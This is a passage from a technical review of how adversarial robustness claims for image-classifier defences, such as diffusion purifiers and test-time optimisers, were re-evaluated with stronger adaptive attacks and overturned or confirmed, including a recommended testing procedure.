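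Du and colleagues therefore separate the attack from the scoring by saving the final adversarial image, or the one with the highest loss, and purifying it again with fresh noise. When they scored DiffAttack's adversarial images this way, DiffPure's accuracy was 55.49% with one new draw and 61.57% with the average of fifty, compared with the 46.88% that Kang and colleagues had reported. For a purifier based on a different type of diffusion model, accuracy was 64.70% and 67.65%, compared with the reported 54.69%.

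Averaging over fifty draws almost always gives the correct answer if most purified copies of an image are correct, and a wrong one if most are wrong. It therefore raised accuracy on clean images, from 89.00% to 93.33%, and on DiffAttack's weaker adversarial images, but lowered it on Du and colleagues' stronger ones, from 45.69% to 42.75%. The last fall in the table is thus due to averaging, not a better attack. DiffPure as designed returns a single draw, which corresponds to the 45.69%. The 42.75% describes a system that purifies every image fifty times, using fifty times the compute.

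Fifty draws also make the result more repeatable. In three trials on the same 60 images, single-draw accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33%, and fifty-draw accuracy from 55.00% to 58.33%. Extra draws don't make up for a small sample, though. The fifty-draw average on those 60 images was 56.67%, compared with 41.76% for the same kind of attack on all 510 images.

Stopping at the first error is the right way to score an attacker who can resubmit an image until it works. But this is a different threat from an attacker who gets one attempt, and an evaluator who allows retries against one defence has to allow them against every defence in the comparison.

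### An attack with a different budget

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) also corrected faults in how earlier attacks computed gradients through diffusion purifiers, and introduced a low-frequency attack. This attack makes broad, gradual changes in brightness and colour instead of fine-grained ones. A denoiser trained to remove pixel-level noise is less likely to remove such changes, because natural photographs are full of them.

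The low-frequency attack does not keep to the usual pixel limit. Wang and colleagues point out that DiffBreak limits LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares how a trained network represents two images, but not the ℓ∞ norm. A smooth change can have a small perceptual distance while changing many pixels by far more than 8 steps.

DiffBreak's low-frequency results therefore do not belong in the series that runs from 70.64% to 42.75%, and they are not comparable with the 73.71% of the leading network on RobustBench. A fair comparison would require running the same low-frequency attack on an adversarially trained network. The attack is still relevant to anyone who deploys a purifier, because a real attacker only needs a picture that looks acceptable. Wang and colleagues report that DiffBreak was less effective than their own simpler attack under the same perceptual limit.

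### Are realistic reconstructions harder to attack?

The best argument for the defenders is that a purifier that produces realistic images may be hard to attack for reasons other than poor gradients. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with learned image compressors, networks that discard part of an image and then rebuild it. Some compressors are trained only to stay close to the original, and they tend to leave blurs or artefacts. Others are also trained to make the result look natural by inventing plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves. These compressors use no random noise and run about 2,400 times as fast as the diffusion purifier in the comparison, so strong attacks on them are practical to run.

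One compressor, CRDR, let Räber and colleagues adjust the level of realism within a single network. They attacked CRDR on ImageNet with exact gradients.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | 4/255, 10 steps | 4/255, 400 steps | 8/255, 10 steps | 8/255, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism | 46.14% | 16.24% | 7.68% | 8.56% | 1.52% |
| High realism | 62.02% | 36.10% | 19.22% | 24.36% | 6.46% |

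The high-realism setting was more robust in every test. Its higher clean accuracy explains only part of the advantage. At 4/255 and 400 steps, the system kept 31% of its clean accuracy with high realism and 17% with low realism.

Räber and colleagues also looked for gradient masking and found a clear example in a different compressor, Hyperprior. It kept about 79% accuracy under a 400-step attack at 8/255, and the attack did no better with Hyperprior's real gradients than with random numbers in their place. When they instead used gradients from a separate network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 0.02%. Against the realistic version of CRDR, gradients from an imitation network were less effective than the true gradients at 4/255 and 8/255, so the true gradients evidently carried useful information. The loss was about equally jagged at both levels of realism, but varied about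 six times as much as for the bare classifier.

This is reasonable evidence that realism helps and that extra masking is not the explanation, but weaker evidence that realistic purifiers are robust. Most of the paper's comparisons used only ten attack steps, and 400 steps removed nearly half of the remaining accuracy at 4/255 and almost three-quarters at 8/255. At 8/255, accuracy was still falling between 200 and 400 steps. In a small test at 8/255, Räber and colleagues also reduced the accuracy of an improved diffusion purifier by Lee and Kim to around 20%, even though diffusion models produce very realistic images.

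### Attacks that transfer between purifiers

Transfer attacks computed on the classifier alone do badly against diffusion purifiers. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Li and colleagues found that DiffPure kept 91.49% accuracy under such an attack, compared with 93.93% on clean images. Accuracy stayed above 92% under attacks that only queried the system.

Wang and colleagues instead computed the attack through a different purifier from the one being attacked. Their method, PGDTransfer, runs ordinary PGD, with gradients averaged over random draws, through a diffusion purifier whose chain is short enough to differentiate directly. They then tested the resulting images on eight other purifiers, including a simple averaging filter, JPEG compression and DiffPure. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. They counted only images that every system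 classified correctly before the attack, so existing errors did not inflate the figure.

The attack never used the target purifier's gradients, so gradient masking in the target could not stop it. These purifiers therefore share many real adversarial examples. Keeping the purifier secret also helps little, because an attacker can work with a public one. If a system switches at random between several purifiers, the same image may fool all of them.

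Wang and colleagues gave the attacker one advantage in this experiment by putting the same classifier behind every purifier, so the attack had already run against the target's classifier. They respond that a shared classifier is not enough for an attack to transfer, since attacks computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers. Someone attacking a real system would usually have to guess the classifier as well, and would probably succeed less often.

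### What was left, compared with adversarial training

On CIFAR-10 at the standard ℓ∞ budget, DiffPure's original robust accuracy of 70.64% was near the best results for adversarial training, but the revised figure of 45.69% is 28 points below the leading network's 73.71%. On ImageNet, the DiffPure paper reported 40.93% at 4/255 with one common classifier. Du and colleagues measured 24% with a single purification, though on only 100 images.

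Purifiers still do better than adversarially trained networks against kinds of attack that neither defence was designed for. Li and colleagues compared an adversarially trained network with two purifiers on CIFAR-10 under three norms. They used AutoAttack on the network and their own exact-gradient attack on the purifiers.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
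| Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure, five denoising steps | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM, five denoising steps | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

ADBM is Li and colleagues' own purifier. DiffPure relies on noisy attacked images being similar enough to noisy clean ones for an ordinary diffusion model to restore them. For ADBM, Li and colleagues trained such a model further to turn noisy attacked images into the clean originals, for about a tenth as many steps as the original training. This extra training used only ℓ∞ attacks, but accuracy also improved under the other two norms.

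This comparison favours the purifiers because every adversarially trained network in it had trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Du and colleagues measured DiffPure at 70.00% with one purification and 77.65% with fifty. Chen and colleagues tested a static network trained against ℓ2 attacks, and it appears to do better than DiffPure at both that budget and the usual ℓ∞ budget. DiffPure's clearest remaining advantage is against ℓ1 attacks and other changes that a static network's developer did not train for.

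Adding a purifier to a network that is already robust may not help either. Räber and colleagues put their realistic compressor in front of eleven of the top models on RobustBench, and accuracy fell for every one. Purification is more useful to someone who cannot retrain their classifier. In Li and colleagues' tests, the undefended network had 0.00% robust accuracy under all three norms, and DiffPure raised this to between 42% and 61% without changing the network.

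## Whether test-time optimisation changes what an attacker can reach

Diffusion purifiers gave undefended classifiers some protection but tended not to improve robust ones. Croce and colleagues found a similar division in 2022 when they re-tested nine test-time optimisation defences, all of which predate DiffPure. For each defence, they compared the robust accuracy of the whole system with that of its static model. If the optimisation moves the decision boundary away from the inputs, the whole system should stay more accurate than the static model under the best available attacks. If it only makes the boundary harder to find, that advantage should disappear once an attack finds the boundary.

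The results below are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, except those for closed-loop control, which are at 2/255. A discriminator is a network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones. The last column gives the running time as a multiple of the static model's.

| Defence | What it does for each input | Reported | Re-evaluated | Static model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Lets the features settle under a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
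| Closed-loop control (2/255) | Corrects the activations at each layer | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Hedge defence | Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | Raises confidence in the classifier's own guess | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification (SOAP) | Makes the outputs for two altered copies agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
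| ATLD+ | Takes one step towards "clean" on a discriminator | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-Purifier | Takes ten steps towards "clean" on a discriminator | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive reversal | Lowers the contrastive loss | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Score-based purification (ADP) | Adds noise, then follows a learned score | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

SODEF, the hedge defence, the anti-adversary, AID-Purifier and contrastive reversal were each added to an adversarially trained network, and none of them improved on it. Most of the tests used 1,000 images, so a deficit of one or two points is weak evidence that a defence does harm. With two other static models, the hedge defence made almost no difference (59.2% with and without it, and 45.2% compared with 45.0%). AID-Purifier's deficit of 5.5 points is stronger evidence. On SVHN, however, it raised a poorly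 trained network from 10.5% to 25.0%, though Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training reaches more than 40% on that dataset.

The other four defences started from static models with little or no robustness. Closed-loop control, SOAP and ATLD+ each added less than six points, while ADP added much more.

The 34.5% for closed-loop control comes from a reproduction of the original test. The defence's developers had reported 50% and argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the gradients of the optimisation were too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues treated the finished corrections as constants and differentiated only the final pass through the network. An attack using this approximate gradient reduced accuracy to 5.6%.

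At 518 times the normal running time, a system that could classify 10,000 images a second would manage about 19.

### Raising confidence without changing decisions

The anti-adversary is the clearest example of a defence that hides the decision boundary without moving it. The method in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) takes the class that the classifier predicts for the received image, changes the image in two gradient steps to make the classifier more confident in that prediction, and classifies the result. Each step can change a pixel value by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two steps together can change it more than nine times as much as the attacker can.

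A classifier with a single input x might answer A if x is above 0.5 and B otherwise, and give A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))). At x = 0.52, the probability of A is 60%. The defence moves the input up by 0.3 to 0.82, where the probability of A is 99.8%. At x = 0.48, the classifier's guess is B, so the defence moves the input down to 0.18, where the probability of B is 99.8%. An attacker still needs to push the original input just past 0.5, but the probabilities are now almost flat on both sides of that boundary, so they give the attacker little indication of where it is.

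Under AutoAttack, the defence appeared to raise an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 60.53% to 79.21%. Croce and colleagues then used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries per image, RayS reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defence.

The defended system's true robust accuracy is lower still. APGD examples transferred from the static model reduced both systems' accuracy to 63.7%. The two systems make the same decisions, apart from rare numerical exceptions, so the static network's 60.53% accuracy under AutoAttack is also an upper bound on the defended system's robust accuracy.

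Alfarra and colleagues knew that any image that fools the static classifier also fools the defended one. They called an attacker who exploits this the least realistic case and presented the static network's robustness as a minimum for their system, but it is also the maximum. They argued that attackers who can only query a system are more realistic, and accuracy under one such attack did rise from 66.2% to 80.7%. However, that attack relies on confidence scores. An operator could withhold these by returning only the label, and RayS would still work without them.

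### Attacking every image along the path

SOAP uses a criterion that doesn't depend on the classifier's guess. Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, trained a network to classify images and also to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image, such as a flipped copy and a cropped one. They reasoned that an attack that disturbs the network's internal features should disturb both tasks, and the second task needs no label. At test time, the purifier therefore adjusts the image in five gradient steps to make the two outputs agree. It repeats this for eleven limits on how much the image may change and keeps the version with the best agreement.

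The reported 51.02% is the accuracy under the single-step FGSM attack. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 51.42%, under the stronger, iterative PGD attack, which was already a warning sign of gradient masking.

Shi and colleagues did test an attacker who knew about the defence. This attacker maximised

L_cls − β · L_aux

where L_cls is the classification loss, L_aux is the disagreement between the two copies, and β sets the balance. A positive β should produce images that fool the classifier and leave the purifier little to correct. Accuracy after purification went up instead, and the developers concluded that knowing about the defence gave an attacker no advantage. But their attack evaluated both losses on the image before purification, and never took account of what the purifier would do to it.

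Croce and colleagues ran the real purifier at every step of the attack. Instead of using only the gradient at the final purified image, as in the usual BPDA attack, they averaged the gradients over the images x₁ to x_K that the purifier passed through on the way:

attack direction = sign( (1/K) Σ ∇L(f(xₖ), y) )

This pushes the whole path towards a wrong answer, so the attack depends less on where the purifier stops. After 1,000 iterations, accuracy was 3.7%.

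The same mistake affected evaluations of other defences. In AID-Purifier's own evaluation, the adaptive attack also combined the classification loss with the purifier's criterion, and it did no better than an ordinary attack. In contrastive reversal's own evaluation, the adaptive attack did worse than an ordinary one. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the ordinary perturbation, so a worse result reflects a failure of the attack and is not evidence that the defence works.

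### Testing a defence on clean images by mistake

Contrastive reversal had a reported accuracy of 67.79% under AutoAttack, 64.64% under 50-step PGD and 63.83% under another standard attack. AutoAttack should have been the strongest of the three, but accuracy was highest under it. Croce and colleagues traced the anomaly to a default setting that had misled the developers of several defences.

AutoAttack returns the original image unchanged if it cannot fool the classifier or if the classifier already gets the image wrong. This does not affect the score when an evaluator tests that classifier directly. In a transfer test, however, the evaluator attacks the static model and then feeds the returned images, many of which are clean, to the defended system.

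SODEF's static model had a robust accuracy of 53.9% and a clean accuracy of about 85%. AutoAttack would therefore have returned about 69 of every 100 images unchanged, 54 because the attack failed and 15 because the model already misclassified them.

Transferring AutoAttack's images from the static model to the defended one favours the defence. Test-time optimisation usually corrects some images that fooled the static model and misclassifies others that had nearly fooled it. AutoAttack replaces these near misses with clean images, so the test counts the corrections but leaves out most of the new errors. When Croce and colleagues transferred the highest-loss image from each attack, whether or not it had succeeded, SODEF's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%, turning an apparent gain of seven points over the static model into a small loss. For the hedge defence, the same change lowered accuracy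 from 69.2% to 65.9%.

It lowered accuracy for contrastive reversal from 67.0% to 63.9%, still above the static model's 59.4%. A direct attack with BPDA, averaged over 16 random draws, then lowered it to 58.4%. With the random seed fixed, accuracy was 56.4%, so randomness accounted for only about two points.

The attack on contrastive reversal may have been unfair to the defence, which compares each image with others in the same batch, because the attacker had altered all of them. Croce and colleagues therefore built a version that used separate comparison images, which the attacker could not see. That version did not beat the static model even under transfer attacks. They also had to cut the batch from 512 images to 50 to run the test on one graphics card, which may have weakened the defence. But their transfer result of 63.9% matched the original 63.83%, so the smaller batch probably made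 little difference.

### The defence that kept some protection

ADP is closely related to DiffPure. It adds noise to the image and moves the noisy image ten steps in the direction given by a score network. It does this ten times with different noise and averages the classifier's probabilities over the ten results.

The purifier's developers measured 69.71% robust accuracy with an attack that treated purification as the identity function. Croce and colleagues considered this approximation unnecessary, because each purification step is an ordinary pass through the score network and software can differentiate it directly. Ten steps of APGD, using exact gradients averaged over 200 draws at each step, lowered accuracy to 33.7%.

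Half of the reported robustness disappeared, but the static classifier had 0.0% robust accuracy, so ADP still protected about a third of the images. The purifier may have moved the decision boundary, or the attacker may not have been able to find one perturbation that worked for most noise draws, and the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A longer attack might lower the figure, since ten steps is few for a randomised purifier.

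ADP also differs from the other eight defences because its criterion comes from a score network that Croce and colleagues describe as a standalone component. The second networks in SOAP, ATLD+, closed-loop control, AID-Purifier and contrastive reversal depend on the static model's features or were trained jointly with it, while the hedge defence and the anti-adversary use the classifier's own outputs. An attacker who can manipulate the classifier's features can often manipulate such a criterion too. An independent model of images can supply information that the classifier lacks. ADP alone is weak evidence for this explanation, but DiffPure, which also uses a separate generative model, kept 45.69% accuracy under exact gradients.

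### A procedure for testing

Because a different attack worked best for different defences, Croce and colleagues recommend a series of tests instead of a single standard attack.

1. Attack the static model and other robust models, and transfer the results to the defended system. This avoids the defence's gradients. Keep the highest-loss image from each failed attack, not the clean one.
2. Run attacks that only query the system, including one that uses only the predicted label, on both the defended system and the static model. If the defence's advantage disappears under the label-only attack, it has probably distorted the confidence scores without changing the decisions.
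3. Where the software can compute gradients, run APGD through the whole defence with several losses and restarts. ATLD+ takes a single differentiable step, but its developers relied on transfer attacks. A direct attack with 100 restarts cut its accuracy from 65.07% to 12.6%.
4. Where gradients are missing or vanish, combine APGD with BPDA and try several stand-ins for the purifier. The identity function is one option, and averaging over intermediate images, as in the attack on SOAP, is another.
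5. If the defence is random, average over draws with EOT or fix the seed at each attack step. Fixing the seed also shows how much of the score depends on randomness.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence and check that it does better than the general ones. If it does worse, the attack needs more work.

The evaluator should then count the defence as failing on an image if any of the attacks succeeds. Kulkarni and Weng (2024) did this with nine attacks in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*. They re-tested the hedge defence, SODEF and the anti-adversary on three static networks, and the defences changed robust accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.50 points. This independently supports the earlier finding that these three defences add almost no robustness to an already robust network.

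Kulkarni and Weng also tested their own defence, which runs the network twice without optimisation. The first pass, on a slightly noisy copy of the image, produces a provisional class. The second pass keeps mainly the neurons that matter most for that class, typically 50 of several hundred in a late layer. On CIFAR-10, this improved worst-case robust accuracy by 0.89 to 1.76 points across six networks, but doubled the running time.

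The noise was essential. Without it, one version of the defence scored 56.12% over all nine attacks, the same as the static network. It scored 59.00% under AutoAttack, so an evaluator who used only AutoAttack would have reported a false improvement of nearly three points.

Later developers have followed this advice to different degrees. *ATAC* (2025), a test-time defence for a model that matches images with text, includes two attacks that target its whole pipeline with full access to its settings. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports an EOT attack on its own method, but limits its robustness claim to transfer attacks and describes a fully adaptive attacker as an open challenge.

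### Checking the attack before trusting the score

Even after all these tests, the attacks may have been too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed testing an attack by planting adversarial examples in a copy of the defended model and checking whether the attack finds them.

For each clean image, the evaluator generates random points well inside the permitted budget and others at its edge. The evaluator then replaces only the network's last layer, training the new one to answer 0 for the inner points and 1 for the edge points. The clean image gets a 0, so every edge point is an adversarial example within the attacker's budget. Finally, the evaluator runs the original attack, with its original settings, on the modified network.

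A good attack should succeed almost every time, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also try about as many random guesses as the attack makes queries. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the planted examples are too easy to find and the test is little use for judging the attack.

The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the test. Later attacks had weakened or broken all thirteen. In one of the failed evaluations, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The developers had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack, so the model kept shifting while the attacker searched. Fixing these statistics and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 produced a perfect test score. The improved attack also lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1%.

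A reliable evaluation must pass the test, but a faulty one can pass too. In one case, the attack pushed images away from the predicted label instead of the correct one, and so sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not reveal this flaw because the modified network classifies every clean image correctly. The test's difficulty also matters, because an adequate attack can fail a very hard test. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest setting and making the test easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the attack with random guessing.

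For a test-time optimiser, the evaluator could keep the purifier and most of the classifier fixed and replace only the last layer. That would work best for a deterministic purifier that doesn't use the last layer. The anti-adversary uses the classifier's prediction, so replacing the last layer would also change the defence. With a random purifier, a planted example might work on one draw and fail on the next. The test had a similar difficulty with mixup inference, where Zimmermann and colleagues had to skip a few images.

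### Defences that learn from the test inputs

Some defences update the classifier using the images that arrive at test time. An attacker who changes the submitted images therefore also changes the network that will classify them. Chen, Wu and colleagues studied several such defences in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021, published at ICLR 2022). "Transduction" here means learning from the unlabelled inputs that the system has to classify.

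RMC retrains the network on the training images most similar to each new input and keeps the changes for the next input. DENT adjusts the network's normalisation layers on each batch to make its predictions more confident, then resets them before the next batch. DANN trains a new network for every test set, using a method meant for unlabelled data from an unfamiliar source.

BPDA is a poor fit here, because the defence is an entire training procedure. Chen and colleagues let the attacker simulate it instead:

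1. Attack the current network.
2. Run the defence on the attacked images to obtain an updated network.
3. Add this network to a list, and compute a new attack that works against all the networks on the list.
4. Repeat, and submit whichever set of images did best against the network that the defence produced from it.

An image that fools many versions of the network will probably also fool the version the defender ends up with. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) had already used this idea to break RMC. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The final row is Chen and colleagues' own defence.

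| Defence | Static model | AutoAttack, transferred | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| DENT, most robust network tested | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.3% |
| DANN, ordinary network | 0.0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial retraining for each batch | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

The DENT paper reported gains of more than 20 points, but Chen and colleagues found changes of between −0.6 and +2.4 points across seven networks. Even these results apply only when batches arrive in their natural order. An attacker who could collect many images and choose which ones to submit together broke DENT completely.

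Adversarial retraining did better. After receiving a batch, the defender trains a new network from scratch with PGD, using random choices the attacker cannot predict. The attacker trained ten such networks and looked for perturbations that fooled all of them, but the perturbations did not transfer well to the defender's network. Robust accuracy rose by almost nine points on CIFAR-10 and from 86.6% to 94.3% on MNIST.

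This improvement doesn't require the new network's boundary to be further from the inputs. Mądry and colleagues had already found that attacks lose strength when they transfer between independently trained copies of a network. Retraining forces the attacker to rely on transfer, because the final network doesn't exist until after the attack. The protection holds if the attacker gets only one attempt and the new network stays secret, though an attacker with more than ten practice networks might reduce it. The defender must also complete a full adversarial training run for every batch, which takes more computation than most systems could spare.

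### How much nine failures can show

Despite these results, Croce and colleagues saw promise in test-time optimisation. They suggested that its heavy use of computation could become an advantage if each unit of the defender's computation forced the attacker to use more. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) pursues this idea by sending each input through two purification paths, both of which an adaptive attacker has to take into account. Adding more paths would further increase the computation an attacker needs.

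Adversarial examples still exist when finding them takes more computation, and attackers can often avoid much of the extra work. Croce and colleagues attacked the 20-step hedge defence using a five-step version, and the perturbations still worked on the full system. The defender has to run the full procedure on every input, including clean ones, while an attacker needs the extra computation only for the images they choose to attack. This could still deter someone who needs a new adversarial example every few seconds, but it offers little protection against someone who needs only one.

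Nine failures are stronger evidence about the evaluations than about the whole class of defences. The new attack lowered the reported accuracy in every case, and by more than half for SOAP, ATLD+, closed-loop control and ADP.

The case against test-time optimisation as a class is weaker. If the nine defences were a random sample and none beat a good adversarially trained network, up to about 28% of all such defences could still be successful, since nine straight failures would have at least a 5% chance. The nine were not a random sample, and most shared the weakness of using a criterion that depended on the classifier under attack. Their failures are good evidence against that design, but much weaker evidence against optimisers guided by a separate model.

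A deterministic optimiser that starts from the same parameters every time gives the same answer for the same image, so a large enough static network could in principle learn the same function. For such optimisers, this weakens the claim that test-time optimisation can provide robustness that no static model can. An optimiser that uses fresh randomness or information from other inputs is different, because it can change the classifier after the attacker has committed to an image. Adversarial retraining gained nine points from this unpredictability.

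The strongest remaining case for optimisation itself is an optimiser guided by an accurate generative model that is independent of the classifier. ADP was an early version of this design, and the newer diffusion-based optimisers are its successors.

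## How well the newest diffusion-based optimisers have been tested

AAOpt and TARO take their guidance from a diffusion model that is independent of the classifier, so they avoid the weakness that most of the nine failed defences shared. Wesego and Rooshenas, who developed both, report robust accuracies of 85–89% on CIFAR-10 at the standard ℓ∞ budget, compared with 73.71% for the best adversarially trained network. If those figures are right, test-time optimisation is far more robust than any static model so far. But no one besides Wesego and Rooshenas seems to have published an attack on either method, although AAOpt's code is public.

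### The developers' results

The main test runs PGD for 20 steps and averages the gradients over 20 random draws. The defended system averages its predictions over 20 purifications. Each trial uses 512 images and a classifier with no adversarial training.

In the table, TARO-2 is the version of TARO with two noise levels, and TARO-2-AA combines it with AAOpt's learned model of adversarial residuals. Score-Opt-O is the basic version of Score-Opt. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 in every column except the last, where the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak* has a perceptual limit instead.

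| Defence | PGD, one-step gradient | BPDA | AutoAttack, full loop | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 51.25% | 81.40% | Not given | 0.0% |
| Score-Opt-O | 64.96% | 81.36% | 74.22% | Not given |
| AAOpt | 85.12% | 91.36% | 85.54% | 85.41% |
| TARO-2 | 88.27% | 88.90% | 71.09% | Not given |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.91% | 92.49% | 87.50% | 90.10% |

Three adversarially trained networks of the same size scored between 64.95% and 66.01% in the main comparison. TARO-2 also had higher clean accuracy than any of them, at 93.41%, slightly below the undefended classifier's 94.78%. The faster variant of Score-Opt reached 65.62%, and TARO with three noise levels reached 88.57%.

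With a larger classifier, TARO-2 scored 88.56% and AAOpt 85.05%, compared with 72.46% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. Likelihood maximisation scored 71.68% in the same comparison, and its clean accuracy was 87.89%.

Wesego and Rooshenas appear to have re-run only AAOpt under exactly the same conditions as TARO, so the other figures in the main comparison may come from attacks of different strength. DiffPure's 51.25%, for example, is higher than the 45.69% that Du and colleagues measured with exact gradients.

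This protection is also slow. At the speed measured for five steps, TARO-2 would need about 0.9 seconds per image on a professional graphics card to run 20 purifications of 20 steps each.

### Differentiating through an inner loop

An attack on one of these purifiers is an optimisation that contains another optimisation. Let G be the purifier's objective and z₀ the image it receives. A purifier that uses plain gradient descent computes

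zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η∇G(zₖ)

for a fixed number of steps of size η and passes the last image to the classifier. The attacker has to work out how that last image would change if the first one changed slightly. To do this, the attacker unrolls the loop, which means treating the updates as successive layers of one long network and applying the chain rule to all of them. Each update contributes the factor

I − η∇²G(zₖ)

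where I is the identity matrix and ∇²G is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of G. Second derivatives appear because the update itself already contains a first derivative. For a CIFAR-10 image the Hessian has more than nine million entries, but the software only needs to multiply it by a vector and never has to write it out.

An evaluator can easily lose the Hessian by accident. In PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the function that computes ∇G returns values that can't be differentiated again unless the programmer sets an option called create_graph. The purifier produces the same images either way, but without the option the outer attack treats ∇G as a constant, so every factor becomes I. The attack is then BPDA with the identity function as its stand-in, even if the evaluator believes it uses exact gradients. Averaging over more random draws does not restore the missing term.

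Wesego and Rooshenas found this error in the evaluation of another purifier, CLIPure (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025). It uses CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings and matches each image with the closest caption. One version of CLIPure moves the image's embedding towards that of a blank caption, "a photo of a.", before comparing it with the class names. The other uses a diffusion model of CLIP's embeddings. *CLIPure* reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0%, respectively, on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with a previous best of 71.7%. When Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing derivatives, both fell to 0.0%.

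The faulty gradient thus accounted for all of the robustness in two scores about as high as TARO's. Wesego and Rooshenas point out that this does not make every test-time optimiser ineffective. One important difference is that CLIPure purifies the embedding after CLIP has processed the attacked image, whereas TARO purifies the image before it reaches the classifier. But the result shows that a single wrong setting can produce a high score even with a standard attack suite.

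Developers still test new optimisers with approximate gradients. *PurSAMERE* (2026), for example, uses BPDA to test its purifier because the purifier is "not readily differentiable due to projection/clipping and iterative optimization". Neither obstacle rules out a better attack, because clipping has a derivative almost everywhere and an attacker can unroll an iterative loop.

### The one-step approximation

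Wesego and Rooshenas argue in their appendix that an attacker has to differentiate through the whole loop, but their main test uses what they call a one-step gradient approximation, which they carried over from their evaluation of AAOpt.

TARO holds its target image fixed during each update by means of a stop-gradient, an instruction to the software to treat the target as a constant. This saves the purifier from differentiating the denoiser. But the target T(x) still depends on x, so the true derivative of the update x + 2α(T(x) − x) is

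(1 − 2α)I + 2αJ

where J is the matrix of derivatives of T. An attacker therefore has to differentiate the target even though the purifier doesn't. If the stop-gradient stays in force during the attack, the software returns only (1 − 2α)I, which points in the same direction as BPDA. Setting create_graph does not change this.

An example image with just two numbers shows how much each shortcut can leave out. Suppose the target's first number is always 0 and its second always matches the current image's. With 2α at 0.2, each update multiplies the image's first number by 0.8, so after 20 updates only about 1.2% of any change to that number remains, while a change to the second number remains in full. As in the earlier BPDA example, the classifier's loss rises by 3 per unit of the first number and by 1 per unit of the second.

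| How the attacker differentiates | Gradient, up to scale | Gain from a small step of fixed ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Through all 20 updates | (0.035, 1) | 100% |
| Through one update | (2.4, 1) | 42% |
| With the stop-gradient in force | (3, 1) | 35% |

The one-step attacker puts most of the perturbation into a change that the purifier will remove, and does only slightly better than BPDA. All three gradients have the same signs here, so an ℓ∞ attack would be weaker only if the denoiser also mixed pixels together, as real denoisers do.

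The BPDA results fit this explanation. In that test, BPDA lowered accuracy from its clean level by only 1.7 points for TARO-2, 0.7 for AAOpt and 0.4 for TARO-2-AA. Withstanding such a weak attack is very little evidence that a purifier is robust, since DiffPure also kept 81.40% accuracy under BPDA. Räber and colleagues saw the same contrast in a small test on another diffusion purifier. Gradients from a network trained to imitate the purifier did no better than random noise, while 100 steps with gradients through the whole defence reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%.

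The defence's settings also changed between tests, although a deployed purifier has to use one configuration against every attack. For TARO-2, the noise schedule started twice as high under BPDA as under PGD, and clean accuracy was 90.62% under BPDA and 93.41% under PGD. For TARO-2-AA, the step size was five times as large under PGD as under BPDA.

### Attacking the full loop

Wesego and Rooshenas ran one test meant to remove the approximation. They used AutoAttack, averaging gradients over random draws and differentiating through the complete purification loop. They tested only 128 images to limit the computation.

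For a measured accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

TARO-2's 71.09% has a margin of error of 8 points either way, so its accuracy on all test images under this attack could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 79%. The margin for TARO-2-AA's 87.50% is 6 points.

TARO-2's fall from 88.27% to 71.09% is too large to be sampling error, which is about 3 points on a 512-image trial. The fall suggests that the one-step test greatly overstated TARO-2's robustness. The new figure is also below the 73.71% of the leading adversarially trained network, but the sample is too small to rank the two.

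Under attack, TARO-2-AA and AAOpt lost only about 3.5 points from their clean accuracy. The two-point gap between them amounts to two or three images, which is too small to be meaningful. Both scored far enough above the leading static network that sampling error can't explain the difference. These results are the best evidence so far for test-time optimisation, but their value depends on whether the attack was strong.

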